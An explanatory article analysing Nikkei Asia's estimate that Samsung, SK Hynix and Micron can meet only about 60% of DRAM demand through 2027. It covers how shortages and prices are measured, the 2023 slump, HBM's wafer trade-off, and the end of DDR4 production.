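# Nikkei Asia's estimate that DRAM makers can meet only 60% of demand through 2027

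## DRAM, the companies that make it, and how a shortage is measured

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make about 90% of the world's DRAM. On 18 April 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that they were expanding production at a pace that would meet only about 60% of demand through the end of 2027. It cited a Counterpoint Research estimate that output had to grow 12% a year to end the shortage, compared with the 7.5% the companies planned.

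DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the main working memory of computers, phones and servers. It holds the programs and data that a processor is using. Each bit is stored in a cell made of one transistor and one tiny capacitor, and a charged or empty capacitor stands for a 1 or a 0. The charge leaks away quickly, so the memory has to rewrite every cell many times a second (manufacturers typically specify at least once every 64 milliseconds), and the data disappear when the power goes off. Flash memory, or NAND, provides permanent storage. The three main DRAM makers also produce NAND, but it has its own market and prices.

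### DDR, LPDDR and HBM

Most DRAM in desktop computers and servers is DDR ("double data rate") memory, and the current generation is DDR5. It usually comes on small plug-in circuit boards called memory modules, or DIMMs. Servers use a sturdier version, the RDIMM. Phones and thin laptops use LPDDR, a low-power version, because battery life matters more in these devices than the ability to swap a module.

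HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, uses the same kind of cell in a different arrangement. The maker stacks 4 to 16 DRAM chips on a base chip, runs vertical connections through the silicon, and places the stack beside an AI processor. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation, exchanges data over 2,048 lines at once, compared with 64 for an ordinary DDR module. It delivers up to 2 terabytes a second, and an AI processor needs that speed to avoid sitting idle while it waits for data.

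Conventional DRAM is all DRAM other than HBM. It includes legacy DRAM, which is older types still in wide use, chiefly DDR3, DDR4 and LPDDR4.

AI data centres buy HBM for their graphics processors and conventional DRAM for the general-purpose processors (CPUs) beside them. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* noted that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with many steps, rely more on CPU servers with standard DDR5. According to Counterpoint figures reported in China by 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), cloud operators used to install four graphics processors for each CPU and now install two, and each CPU socket in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system carries 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. HBM revenue almost doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but HBM's share of all DRAM revenue fell because revenue from DDR rose 500% and from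 LPDDR nearly 400%.

Loose use of these terms has already caused confusion about the April estimate. Wccftech's *Memory Makers Will Only Meet 60% of DRAM Demand Through 2027* applied the figure to all DRAM, while Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* applied it only to HBM.

### From wafer to finished part, and three ways to make more

DRAM chips are made on wafers, polished discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. Inside a fab (a chip factory), machines lay down a thin film of material, print a pattern on it with light, and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat these steps layer by layer for months, until identical chips cover the wafer. The maker then tests the chips, saws the wafer apart and seals the working chips in protective packages.

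Conventional chips are then almost ready for use. Some go to the makers' own module lines and some to independent companies such as Apacer, which buys memory chips and builds them into DIMMs and storage products, according to Tom's Hardware. HBM takes more work because its chips need holes for the vertical connections and the maker has to thin, stack and bond them. One bad layer can spoil a whole stack. Another company then mounts the finished stack next to a processor.

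The total memory capacity that comes out at the end is the bit output, and it is a product of four numbers:

bit output = wafers processed × chips per wafer × bits per chip × yield

Yield is the share of chips that work. At a yield of 80%, a hypothetical fab that processes 100,000 wafers a month, each with room for 1,000 chips of 16 gigabits, would produce 1.28 billion gigabits a month. The owner can raise that output in three ways.

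One way to make more DRAM is to process more wafers. If nothing else changes, a fab that processes 10% more wafers makes 10% more bits. The owner may fit extra machines into an existing building, but beyond a certain point it needs new cleanroom, the dust-free space where the machines stand.

Another is to move to a finer manufacturing process, or node, which shrinks the cells so that each wafer holds more bits. If 1,250 chips fit where 1,000 did, bit output rises by 25% from the same number of wafers. Micron's newest node in volume production is 1-gamma; its Korean rivals use similar names with Latin letters.

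The last is better yield. Going from 80% to 90% adds 12.5%.

The gains multiply, so a fab that managed all three would make about 55% more bits from 10% more wafers. They can also conflict, because a new node usually starts with poor yield. If the invented fab switched to 1,250 chips per wafer but only 60% of them worked, it would get 750 good chips from each wafer instead of 800, and its output would stay lower until engineers improved the yield. That is why makers advertise how quickly they raise yields on a new node. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) announced that 1-gamma had reached mature yields 50% faster than the previous node.

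All three routes were in use in 2026. On a December 2025 call, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, described getting the most out of existing fabs, ramping up new nodes and investing in cleanroom space, and named the 1-gamma node as the main driver of the company's growth in DRAM bits (MarketBeat, 2025). In July, *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026), from the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, described much the same mix across the industry. It added that makers were also saving some production time by switching their lines between products less often.

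Finer nodes alone will probably not meet demand. In AllMind's *Q2 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call*, Micron executive Manish Bhatia recalled the company's position that DRAM needed new wafer capacity to meet long-term demand. If the extra wafers go to HBM, however, bit output will grow more slowly than wafer output, because HBM takes three times the wafer area of conventional DRAM, as TechInsights (2026) estimates. A growth rate for "output" is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it refers to wafers or bits.

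### Who makes it

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States together took about 88% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The fourth-largest maker is CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), a Chinese company. Three much smaller Taiwanese firms, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, rank behind it.

All the shares in the table are shares of revenue. Those up to the second quarter of 2026 come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). For the third quarter, Counterpoint's figures come from *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026), and TrendForce's come from Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The TrendForce shares for Nanya and Winbond are calculated from the revenue TrendForce gave for each company.

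| Maker | Q3 2025 (Counterpoint) | Q2 2026 (Counterpoint) | Q3 2026 (Counterpoint) | Q3 2026 (TrendForce) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 33% | 38% | 38% | 37.8% |
| SK Hynix | 33% | 25% | 29% | 28.7% |
| Micron | 26% | 24% | 21% | 20.6% |
| The three together | 92% | 87% | 88% | 87.1% |
| CXMT | 5% | 10% | 9% | – |
| Nanya | 1% | 2% | – | 2.2% |
| Winbond | – | – | – | 0.8% |

The two firms' figures agree closely. TrendForce put the market at $192.6 billion for the quarter, and the companies Evertiq listed accounted for all but about $19 billion of it. CXMT's 9% share in Counterpoint's count would account for most of the remainder. Nikkei Asia's "about 90%" for the three large makers also fits, because their combined share of revenue was 89% in the first quarter of 2026, just before the article appeared.

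CXMT has risen fastest over the longer run. Financial News' *China's CXMT Surpasses 10% DRAM Market Share* (2026) put its market share below 1% as recently as 2023. The Taiwanese firms use older manufacturing processes, and Evertiq described them as filling gaps that the three large makers leave as they move to newer ones. Nanya's revenue grew by 60% in one quarter, to nearly $4.2 billion. Counterpoint's table for HBM lists only SK Hynix (50% in the second quarter of 2026), Samsung (33%) and Micron (18%).

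A company's share of DRAM revenue can differ from its share of the memory produced. By Counterpoint's count, SK Hynix's revenue share rose four percentage points between the second and third quarters of 2026, while bit shipments across the industry grew by only about 4%. TrendForce attributed the gain to sharp increases in the prices SK Hynix charged cloud customers. Counterpoint measures both shares for flash memory. In the third quarter of 2026, the Chinese maker YMTC shipped 16% of all flash bits but earned 13% of the revenue, because it sells relatively little flash for servers, as 권 (2026) reported in *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위*. CXMT's share of DRAM bits may likewise be above its 9% share of revenue, though the flash figures are not enough to establish that.

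### Two ways to put a percentage on a shortage

Analysts measure a shortage across the whole market with the supply-demand ratio, which is total supply divided by their own estimate of total demand over the same period. Buyers and suppliers are more likely to use the fill rate, the share of the volume customers request that a supplier delivers.

Suppose that buyers will need 100 units of memory next year and makers can supply 90. The supply-demand ratio is 90%. However, buyers who expect a shortage tend to ask for more than they need. If they request 120 units and the makers still deliver 90, the fill rate is 75%, even though supply and the actual need for memory haven't changed.

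The fill rate can also differ between buyers. If large cloud companies request 80 of the 120 units and receive 68, their fill rate is 85%. Smaller firms request the other 40 and receive the remaining 22, a fill rate of 55%.

Actual fill rates also vary by buyer. Han and Chen's *Memory shortage hits 70% order fulfillment; server DRAM prices surge 50%* reported a 70% fill rate for large buyers of server memory in the fourth quarter of 2025. Tom's Hardware put the rate for smaller computer makers and distributors at 35% to 40%. PC Gamer quoted Samsung as saying on an earnings call that its "demand fulfillment rate" was at a record low.

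Estimates for the whole market look much milder. *Forecast* (Pant, 2026), a study for the research firm Gartner, projected in March a 6.3% undersupply for 2026, or a supply-demand ratio of roughly 94%. In July, TrendForce put its "sufficiency ratio" at about -1% to -2% for the year. If that number is the shortfall as a share of demand, which is the natural reading, supply covered about 98% to 99% of demand.

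Published percentages for this shortage range from 35% to 99%, but they don't necessarily contradict one another. Readers can't compare a figure such as 60% with the others without knowing its numerator and denominator.

The milder figures can mislead too, because demand falls when prices rise. If a phone maker puts less memory into a new model because memory has become too expensive, the demand estimate leaves out the extra memory it would have bought at last year's price. Gartner forecast that DRAM prices would rise by 125% in 2026 and that the shortage would eliminate 7% of demand from smartphones and PCs, measured in gigabytes. A supply-demand ratio close to 100% can therefore occur during a severe shortage if high prices have already driven away many buyers.

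### Contract and spot prices

Large buyers negotiate a contract price with the makers, usually once a quarter. DRAM sold outside those deals trades at the spot price, which changes daily and matters most to module makers, distributors and small manufacturers. In late 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, suppliers pushed lower-priority customers into the spot market or told them to wait. The two prices can diverge for months. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) for 22 July forecast a surge in contract prices for server memory while spot trading was thin and buyers were refusing to pay higher prices.

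Some buyers sign long-term agreements, which commit both sides for several years. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* found that these agreements are becoming more common among large buyers, who then depend less on the spot market.

News reports also quote an average selling price, which is revenue divided by the bits sold. It can differ a lot from the contract price of any one product. TechRadar reported that the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. The September price is $3 per gigabit, while Counterpoint's average for all DRAM in the third quarter was $1.90.

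## 2023 to March 2026: from surplus to shortage

Three years before Nikkei Asia's article, DRAM makers had more memory than they could sell. Demand for chips had surged during the pandemic and stayed strong until early 2022. Then inflation and rising interest rates led households and companies to spend less, according to a Reuters report republished by Yole Group. Sales of PCs and phones fell, and memory prices fell faster than the makers could cut costs.

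### The slump and the cuts

In October 2022, SK Hynix (2022) reported that its operating profit had fallen by 60% in one quarter. It expected supply to exceed demand for some time, so it planned to cut its 2023 investment by more than half and gradually make less of its least profitable products. Micron had reduced its investment plans by more than 30% a month earlier. By June 2023, it was also cutting wafer starts, the number of new wafers it puts into production, by close to 30% in both DRAM and NAND (*Further reducing wafer starts to approach 30% in both DRAM and NAND*, 2023).

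Samsung held out longest, rejecting artificial production cuts until April 2023, when it promised to lower memory output to a "meaningful level". According to Asia News Network's *Samsung posts worst quarterly earnings in 14 years*, Samsung had not publicly announced a production cut since 1998.

The table covers 2023. The figure for Samsung's loss comes from NECN, and the figure for its investment comes from Samsung (2024). The figure for SK Hynix's loss comes from SK Hynix (2024), and its investment plan comes from KED Global's *SK Hynix to halve investment after posting first quarterly loss in decade*. Micron's figures come from its results release, *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook* (2023). All the figures cover NAND as well as DRAM, and Samsung's also cover the chips it makes for other companies.

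| Maker | Operating loss in 2023 | Investment in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung (chip division) | 14.88 trillion won | 48.4 trillion won |
| SK Hynix | 7.73 trillion won | Plan: less than half of the 19 trillion won spent in 2022 |
| Micron (year to August 2023) | $5.75 billion | $7.01 billion, down 41% from $11.98 billion |

Micron's revenue halved to $15.5 billion, while the cost of the goods it sold came to almost $17 billion, including a $1.8 billion write-down of unsold stock. It was losing money on its chips even before paying for research and administration.

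Investment fell at SK Hynix and Micron but not at Samsung, which spent 53.1 trillion won across the whole company in 2023, the same as the 2022 figure given in *Samsung Elec Q1 profit likely plunged 96% as chip glut slashes prices*. Samsung spent its memory budget mainly on infrastructure at its Pyeongtaek site and on capacity for HBM, DDR5 and other advanced products.

The cuts mattered later because memory factories take so long to build. Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis* cites a memory-chip executive who said new capacity needs at least two years. Any fab that a maker decided not to start in 2023 would have begun producing in 2025 at the earliest. Makers also stayed cautious after their losses ended. SK Hynix returned to profit in the last quarter of 2023 but still planned to keep any increase in its 2024 investment to a minimum. In late 2025, the same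 executive said makers were wary of building plants that might stand idle if the AI boom passed.

Expansion did not stop altogether. TechInsights estimated the world's DRAM capacity at 2.07 million wafers a month in 2024, and analysts expected it to grow by 8.7% in 2025. The slump probably left makers with less room to expand, but only a sharp rise in demand turned that into a shortage.

### HBM recovered first, then everything else

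Demand for HBM was growing even at the bottom of the slump. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, technology companies rushed to build AI data centres, and memory makers devoted more of their production to the HBM used in Nvidia's processors. SK Hynix was then Nvidia's only supplier of HBM3, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix swings to profit; sees 60% surge in HBM demand*. It increased its HBM3 sales more than fivefold in 2023. Daum's *Samsung's semiconductor slump sees it post worst profit in 15 years* reported that Samsung's HBM output, measured in bits, was 3.5 times as high in the last quarter of 2023 as a year earlier.

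Conventional DRAM took much longer to recover. At the end of 2024, weak PC and phone sales and cheap Chinese chips were still hurting Samsung's conventional memory business, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Impact of Memory Slump... Samsung Electronics Q4 Semiconductor Operating Profit*. TrendForce estimated that DRAM suppliers held 13 to 17 weeks of inventory at the time, so there was no general shortage.

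Suppliers' stock ran down within a year, to three to eight weeks by July 2025 and two to four weeks by October. Demand had recovered as phones sold better than expected and companies replaced old PCs and ordinary data-centre servers. Meanwhile, the makers had shifted production to HBM and begun to phase out DDR4. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights told Reuters that "one could say the industry was caught off-guard".

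AI companies also began to buy a wider range of memory. At first they needed it mainly for AI servers, which use HBM, LPDDR5X and the largest RDIMMs. As the emphasis moved from training language models to running them for users (inference), cloud companies started adding general-purpose servers too. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) linked this change to large additional orders for RDIMMs of many sizes. Cloud companies building for AI were now competing for the same modules as businesses replacing old servers.

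By October 2025, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had asked Micron for as much memory as it could deliver, whatever the price, two people briefed on the talks told Reuters. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sent executives to Korea to lobby Samsung and SK Hynix for supplies. SK Hynix announced that month that it had already sold all the chips it would make in 2026.

Such open-ended orders make demand hard to measure because they have no volume from which to calculate a fill rate. Some buyers were also stocking up in case prices rose further. A trader in Beijing told Reuters that she had hoarded 20,000 DDR4 units, and a computer shop in Tokyo limited customers to eight memory and storage products each. In February 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) described suppliers as having to divide their output based on their own assessment of each customer's actual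 needs.

### What OpenAI signed with Samsung and SK Hynix

On 1 October 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply memory for OpenAI's Stargate data centres, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025). OpenAI runs the Stargate building programme with Oracle and SoftBank, and DIGITIMES put its expected cost at up to $500 billion by 2029. A letter of intent sets out what the parties hope to agree later and doesn't normally oblige the customer to buy a fixed volume or the supplier to deliver one.

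The companies all mentioned 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, but they described the number differently. OpenAI (2025) presented it as a production target for Samsung and SK Hynix. Samsung projected that OpenAI's demand could reach "up to" that level and said it would help meet it. SK Group, the parent of SK Hynix, made the strongest commitment, promising that SK Hynix would set up a production system able to meet OpenAI's demand for HBM of up to 900,000 wafers a month.

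It was also unclear what kind of memory this meant. SK Group referred only to HBM, while Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output*, expected a mixture of HBM and ordinary DDR5. It also cited a Bloomberg report that the makers would deliver whole wafers, and pointed out that nobody had explained who would cut them and package the chips.

In its announcement, OpenAI gave no price, delivery date or division of the work between Samsung and SK Hynix, but promised more details. Reuters later reported that Stargate would need the full amount by 2029. On this evidence, the October agreements did not commit OpenAI to buy 900,000 wafers a month or the makers to produce them.

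The 40% in the Tom's Hardware headline is a share of wafer capacity. It divides the most that OpenAI might want in 2029, 900,000 wafers a month, by the roughly 2.25 million DRAM wafers a month that analysts expected the industry to be able to process in 2025. The calculation is correct, but the two figures are four years apart. If capacity kept growing at 8.7% a year, it would reach about 3.14 million wafers a month in 2029, and 900,000 would be 29% of that.

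The share of bit output would be even lower if most of the wafers were for HBM, which needs more wafer area per bit. But SK Group said the number was more than double the industry's entire HBM capacity at the time, which would put that capacity at under 450,000 wafers a month, or less than a fifth of all DRAM wafers.

The agreements can't have started the shortage, because suppliers' inventories had already fallen steeply by July. The agreements may have made other buyers more anxious to secure memory, but the price rises that followed had several causes, and the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

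### Contract prices almost triple in six months

Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 45% to 50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce. On 5 January 2026, its *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) forecast a further rise of 55% to 60% for the first quarter. Four weeks later, TrendForce raised the forecast to between 90% and 95%. In June, its *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) put the actual increase slightly higher, at about 93% to 98%.

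After the two quarterly rises, a buyer paid 2.8 to 3 times as much in the first quarter of 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025. Counterpoint had forecast a much smaller increase, telling Reuters in late 2025 that memory prices would rise by 30% through the fourth quarter and possibly by another 20% in early 2026, or 56% in all. Its forecast covered "advanced and legacy memory", a slightly different group of products, but that difference can't explain such a large gap.

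Every main type of conventional DRAM became much more expensive. In February, TrendForce forecast that the price of PC memory would more than double in the first quarter and that server memory and LPDDR prices would rise by around 90%, all record increases. PC makers had sold more machines than expected at the end of 2025, and even the largest, which had been promised supplies, were running down their stocks. Cloud companies were willing to pay more to secure supply, so other buyers had to match them or lose their allocation.

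The makers' average selling prices rose less than these contract prices. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Samsung's average rose about 40%, SK Hynix's around 25% and Micron's about 17%. One reason is that the averages include HBM, whose contract prices change less. Micron had also negotiated its contracts before the steepest increases.

TrendForce also published a combined contract-price increase of 50% to 55% for conventional DRAM and HBM. This is hard to reconcile with its figure of 45% to 50% for conventional DRAM alone, because HBM prices were steadier and including them should have lowered the increase. The figure for conventional DRAM alone is safer to use.

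Almost all the extra revenue came from higher prices. Samsung and SK Hynix shipped only a few per cent more bits in the fourth quarter than in the third, and Micron shipped about 4% fewer, yet the industry's DRAM revenue grew by 29% to $53.6 billion. In the first quarter of 2026 it rose another 81%, to $97 billion. SK Hynix's revenue rose by 62.5%, compared with 93.4% at Samsung and 81.6% at Micron, because HBM made up a larger share of its shipments and HBM contract prices were falling in 2026.

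By late 2025, the shortage had reached shoppers and component distributors. In Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district, 32 gigabytes of DDR5 cost about 17,000 yen in mid-October and more than 47,000 yen a few weeks later. In Shenzhen, distributors who used to hold their quotes for a month were changing them daily, and sometimes hourly.

### When people expected the shortage to end

SK Hynix told analysts in 2025 that the memory shortfall would last through late 2027, according to a Citi note cited by Reuters. The reported statement included no estimate of the shortfall's size. In March 2026, Counterpoint named 2028 as the turning point.

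In a February 2026 note, Gartner predicted that PC sales would fall by about a tenth during the year and that laptops under $500 would stop being profitable to make within two years. The second prediction only makes sense if Gartner expected memory to stay expensive until around 2028. Its March estimate of the undersupply covered only 2026, so it doesn't show when Gartner expected the shortage to end.

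The most pessimistic forecast came from Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, who spoke to reporters at an Nvidia conference in California on 16 March. Articles about his remarks disagree on what would be short and when. Yang, Cherney and colleagues (2026), in *SK Group chairman says wafer shortage to last until 2030*, quoted him as expecting "more than a 20% shortage of the wafers". The Korea Times' *SK chairman warns global memory shortage may last through 2030* (2026) reported that he expected an "industry-wide supply shortfall" of over 20% through 2030, which sounds like a shortage of finished memory. The Asia Business Daily's *Chey Tae-won* (2026) also applied the 20% to wafers, but described it as the shortage when he spoke.

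Chey almost certainly meant wafers, specifically the capacity to process them. In all three articles, he blames the shortage on wafers and estimates that adding more would take at least four to five years. New fabs take years to build, but makers can buy blank silicon discs much faster. Chey also warned that focusing too much on HBM could leave phone and PC makers short of conventional DRAM.

A 20% shortage of wafers need not mean a 20% shortage of memory, because the number of bits per wafer can rise. Suppose the industry needs 100 wafers at its present number of bits per wafer but can process only 80. If a new node raises the bits per wafer by 25%, those 80 wafers will hold as much memory as the 100 would have. The shortage of finished memory could therefore end before the shortage of wafer capacity that Chey described, as long as demand doesn't grow in the meantime.

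This may partly explain why SK Hynix's date of late 2027 and its chairman's date of 2030 are so far apart, although the market also tightened a great deal in the four months between the two statements. Chey also had a commercial interest in predicting a long shortage, since customers who expect one are more likely to accept high prices and sign long contracts. But he said he wanted to stabilise DRAM prices and that SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, would probably announce a plan to do so.

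His date seems to rest mainly on how long it takes to build factories. Four to five years from March 2026 is 2030 or early 2031. None of the three articles mentions a forecast of demand for memory by then.

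## Production moves to HBM and away from older DRAM

The large makers had been moving production to HBM for more than two years when Chey warned that too much attention to HBM could leave phone and PC makers short of memory. They had also begun to close the lines that made DDR3, DDR4 and LPDDR4. Both changes hurt buyers of ordinary memory, but while moving wafers from DDR5 to HBM reduces total bit output, converting an old line to a newer process eventually increases it.

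### Why HBM takes more wafer area

An HBM chip is larger than a DDR5 chip of the same capacity, so fewer fit on a wafer. Thousands of vertical connections pass through the chip, and these connections and the clearance around them take up area that could otherwise hold memory cells. The chip also needs extra wiring and circuitry to read many cells at once.

More of those chips then fail. To make the vertical connections, the maker etches deep, narrow holes, fills them with metal and grinds the wafer down to expose the ends of the metal. Silicon this thin warps and cracks easily. One bad layer can spoil a whole stack, so taller stacks are more likely to fail.

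An example with invented numbers shows how these losses combine. Suppose a DDR5 wafer has room for 1,000 chips and 900 of them work. An HBM chip of the same capacity takes up 1.6 times the area, so 625 fit on a wafer. If 80% pass their tests, the maker has 500 chips to stack. Now suppose each layer has a 96% chance of surviving stacking. A stack of 12 then works about 61% of the time (0.96 to the 12th power), and about 306 chips end up in working stacks. The DDR5 wafer yields 2.9 times as many working chips. With 16 layers, only 52% of stacks work and the ratio rises to 3.5.

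This figure, which memory companies call the trade ratio, is the wafer area a bit of HBM uses divided by the area a bit of DDR5 uses. Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) put it at about three for HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, and predicted a higher ratio for HBM4 because of its greater performance and more complex packaging. Micron presented both as industry-wide figures, and TechInsights' estimate of three matches the one for HBM3E. In June 2025, Micron expected the ratio for HBM4 to be above three and "moving towards 4", according to Dafinchi's *MU (2025 - Q3)*, a summary of that quarter's earnings call. In June 2026, Bhatia again gave a figure of more than three and said it was rising with each generation, S&P Global (2026) reported.

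Better yields lower the ratio. Bhatia also reported that HBM4 yields were improving faster than Micron had expected, so the ratio for a new generation is probably highest in the first months of production.

Micron's figure for HBM3E compares HBM and DDR5 made on the same node, but the company doesn't always use the same node for both. Its HBM4 uses the 1-beta node, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), while its newest conventional chips use 1-gamma, which fits 30% more bits into the same area. If a DDR5 wafer holds three times as many bits as an HBM wafer on the same node, a 1-gamma DDR5 wafer holds about 3.9 times as many as a 1-beta HBM4 wafer, assuming similar yields. This larger ratio may better reflect the tradeoff a company faces when deciding what to make in a particular cleanroom.

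### What happens to total output

The trade ratio gives an estimate of how much memory the industry loses when it makes more HBM. The table illustrates this for 100 wafers, assuming a trade ratio of three and no change in manufacturing process. Its figures are not estimates of actual production. One unit of memory is the amount on one wafer of conventional DRAM.

| | HBM on 20% of wafers | HBM on 30% of wafers | Change |
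|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional DRAM | 80 units | 70 units | −12.5% |
| HBM | 6.7 units | 10 units | +50% |
| All DRAM | 86.7 units | 80 units | −7.7% |

The makers would have to process 8.3% more wafers to restore total bit output to its original level. A shift of this size would cancel almost a year of expansion at the 8.7% rate analysts had expected for 2025.

With 8.3% more wafers and 30% of them making HBM, buyers would still get about 5% less conventional DRAM than before. Restoring that supply would take 14.3% more wafers. At a trade ratio of four, the original shift would cut total bits by 8.8% instead of 7.7%, but the cut in conventional memory would still be 12.5% because it depends only on how many wafers the makers take away.

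The loss occurs while HBM's share of wafers is rising. If the share then stayed at 30%, total output could again grow as fast as wafer capacity, but from a lower level. Finer nodes can offset the loss. If bits per wafer rose by 10% during the shift, total output would still grow by about 1.5%, but more slowly than without the shift.

SK Hynix is the DRAM maker most committed to HBM. In the third quarter of 2025, HBM made up only around 20% of its DRAM shipments, according to the Asia Business Daily. If that is a share of bits and the trade ratio was three, HBM used about 43% of the wafers needed for those shipments. The true share of wafers may have been a little lower, because some of the company's conventional DRAM came from older lines that get fewer bits from a wafer.

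In June 2024, when there was still no general shortage, Micron warned that it expected HBM to hold back the growth of all other DRAM and contribute to tight supply "across all end markets". Micron also had less capacity to absorb the shift to HBM than before the slump, because it expected to finish its 2024 financial year with at least 10% less wafer capacity in both DRAM and NAND than at its 2022 peak.

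A year later, Micron expected industry demand for DRAM bits to grow by a high-teens percentage in 2025, and its own supply of non-HBM DRAM to grow more slowly. Most of the $14 billion it planned to invest that year was for HBM, buildings, packaging and testing, and research. Samsung was also moving toward HBM, and in *Samsung’s P4 HBM pivot tightens the 2027 DRAM crunch* (2026), Borecraft expected the company's use of its fourth Pyeongtaek fab for HBM to make conventional DRAM scarcer in 2027.

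### HBM was more profitable, until ordinary memory caught up

In mid-2024, customers paid enough for HBM to justify using three times as much silicon. Micron was earning a higher margin on HBM3E than on its DRAM as a whole, while its gross margin across all products was only about 28%. HBM was also safer, because Micron had already sold all it would make in 2024 and 2025 and had agreed prices for most of the 2025 supply. Sales and prices of PC and phone memory were less certain so soon after a slump.

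Industry profits followed the same pattern. SK Hynix led the recovery from the losses of 2023 as its HBM3E shipments grew, according to Counterpoint's analysis in ICTbusiness' *Samsung Reclaims Top Memory Spot in 4Q25* (2026). During 2025, rising prices for conventional memory also began to lift profits. Micron's gross margin rose 17 percentage points to about 41% in its 2025 financial year. Micron attributed this to selling more high-value data-centre products and to strong DRAM prices across its markets, according to AllMind's *Q4 2025 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*.

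By the third quarter of 2025, HBM may already have lost its advantage in revenue per wafer. Counterpoint Research's *SK hynix Tops DRAM Market for Three Consecutive Quarters* (2025) estimated that HBM brought in 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue. Given its 20% share of shipments, a bit of HBM earned about 2.7 times as much as a bit of conventional DRAM. That is slightly less than the trade ratio of three, so a wafer of HBM earned slightly less than a wafer of conventional memory. Both percentages are rounded, and a small change in either could reverse the result. Revenue per wafer was probably close to equal for the two before the steepest price rises began.

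ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reported from Counterpoint's figures that conventional DRAM prices surged in the second quarter of 2026, while HBM prices were lower than a year earlier. HBM3E had become cheaper, and the launch of HBM4, which should have raised the average HBM price, was late. SK Hynix, which sold the most HBM, again grew more slowly than Samsung and Micron, although it made record profits. In the same quarter, TechInsights found that HBM was selling for nearly the same price as conventional DRAM despite costing about three times as much to make.

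HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell by more than half in the year to the third quarter, because total DRAM revenue grew to 4.7 times its earlier level while HBM revenue not quite doubled. Prices caused the fall, so it doesn't mean that makers produced less HBM.

In late October 2026, Counterpoint's research director, MS Hwang, put the price of DRAM at about $2 a gigabit, up from 20 to 30 cents in the past, with HBM4 heading towards $4, TechRadar reported. The silicon in one gigabit of HBM could make at least three gigabits of DDR5, which would sell for about $6 at the average DRAM price. At $4 a gigabit, HBM4 would bring in a third less revenue than DDR5 from the same wafer, before the extra cost of stacking and packaging. HBM4 would need to sell for $6 a gigabit to match DDR5, or $8 if the same silicon could make four gigabits of DDR5.

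On those figures, moving wafers back to DDR5 would raise the next quarter's profit, but the large makers had several reasons not to do so. Micron had committed its entire 2026 HBM supply to customers by the end of 2025, before conventional DRAM prices reached their 2026 levels. The makers had also paid for stacking and testing equipment that has no use in ordinary DRAM production.

Analysts also expected HBM prices to catch up. A maker that can earn more from DDR5 has good reason to refuse a low offer when its HBM contracts come up for renewal. Li (2026) wrote in *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* that the surge in DDR5 prices gave SK Hynix leverage to charge more for HBM4. Counterpoint expected HBM prices to rise sharply in 2027, and TechInsights expected the premium over other DRAM to widen for the rest of the decade.

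Signs of this shift had appeared by the end of 2026. TrendForce linked a rise in Samsung's average selling price in the third quarter to larger HBM4 shipments, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). It forecast that fourth-quarter contract prices would rise 10% to 15% for conventional DRAM and 15% to 20% with HBM included. The range that includes HBM can be higher only if HBM prices are rising faster than conventional DRAM prices or if expensive HBM4 is making up a larger share of sales. Competition for HBM customers is also growing. Counterpoint expects Samsung to overtake SK Hynix as the largest HBM supplier in 2027, according to 凤凰网.

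High DDR5 prices have removed the original reason for moving wafers to HBM, but few of those wafers have moved back. AI companies are more likely to have to pay more for HBM to keep the wafers they already have than to lose many of them to buyers of conventional memory.

### The end of DDR3, DDR4 and LPDDR4

Legacy DRAM was still cheap when the large makers planned to stop producing most of it. In spring 2025, the Chinese companies CXMT and Fujian Jinhua were reportedly selling memory for half their rivals' prices, which made some new chips cheaper than reused ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung discontinuing DDR4 production in late 2025*. In an announcement on TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #DDR4*, TrendForce attributed the makers' plans to end DDR4 to the much higher margins on HBM, DDR5 and LPDDR5, and expected the last shipments by early 2026. Most of the discontinuation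 notices were for server and PC customers. The makers kept producing DDR4 for consumer electronics because demand there was still strong.

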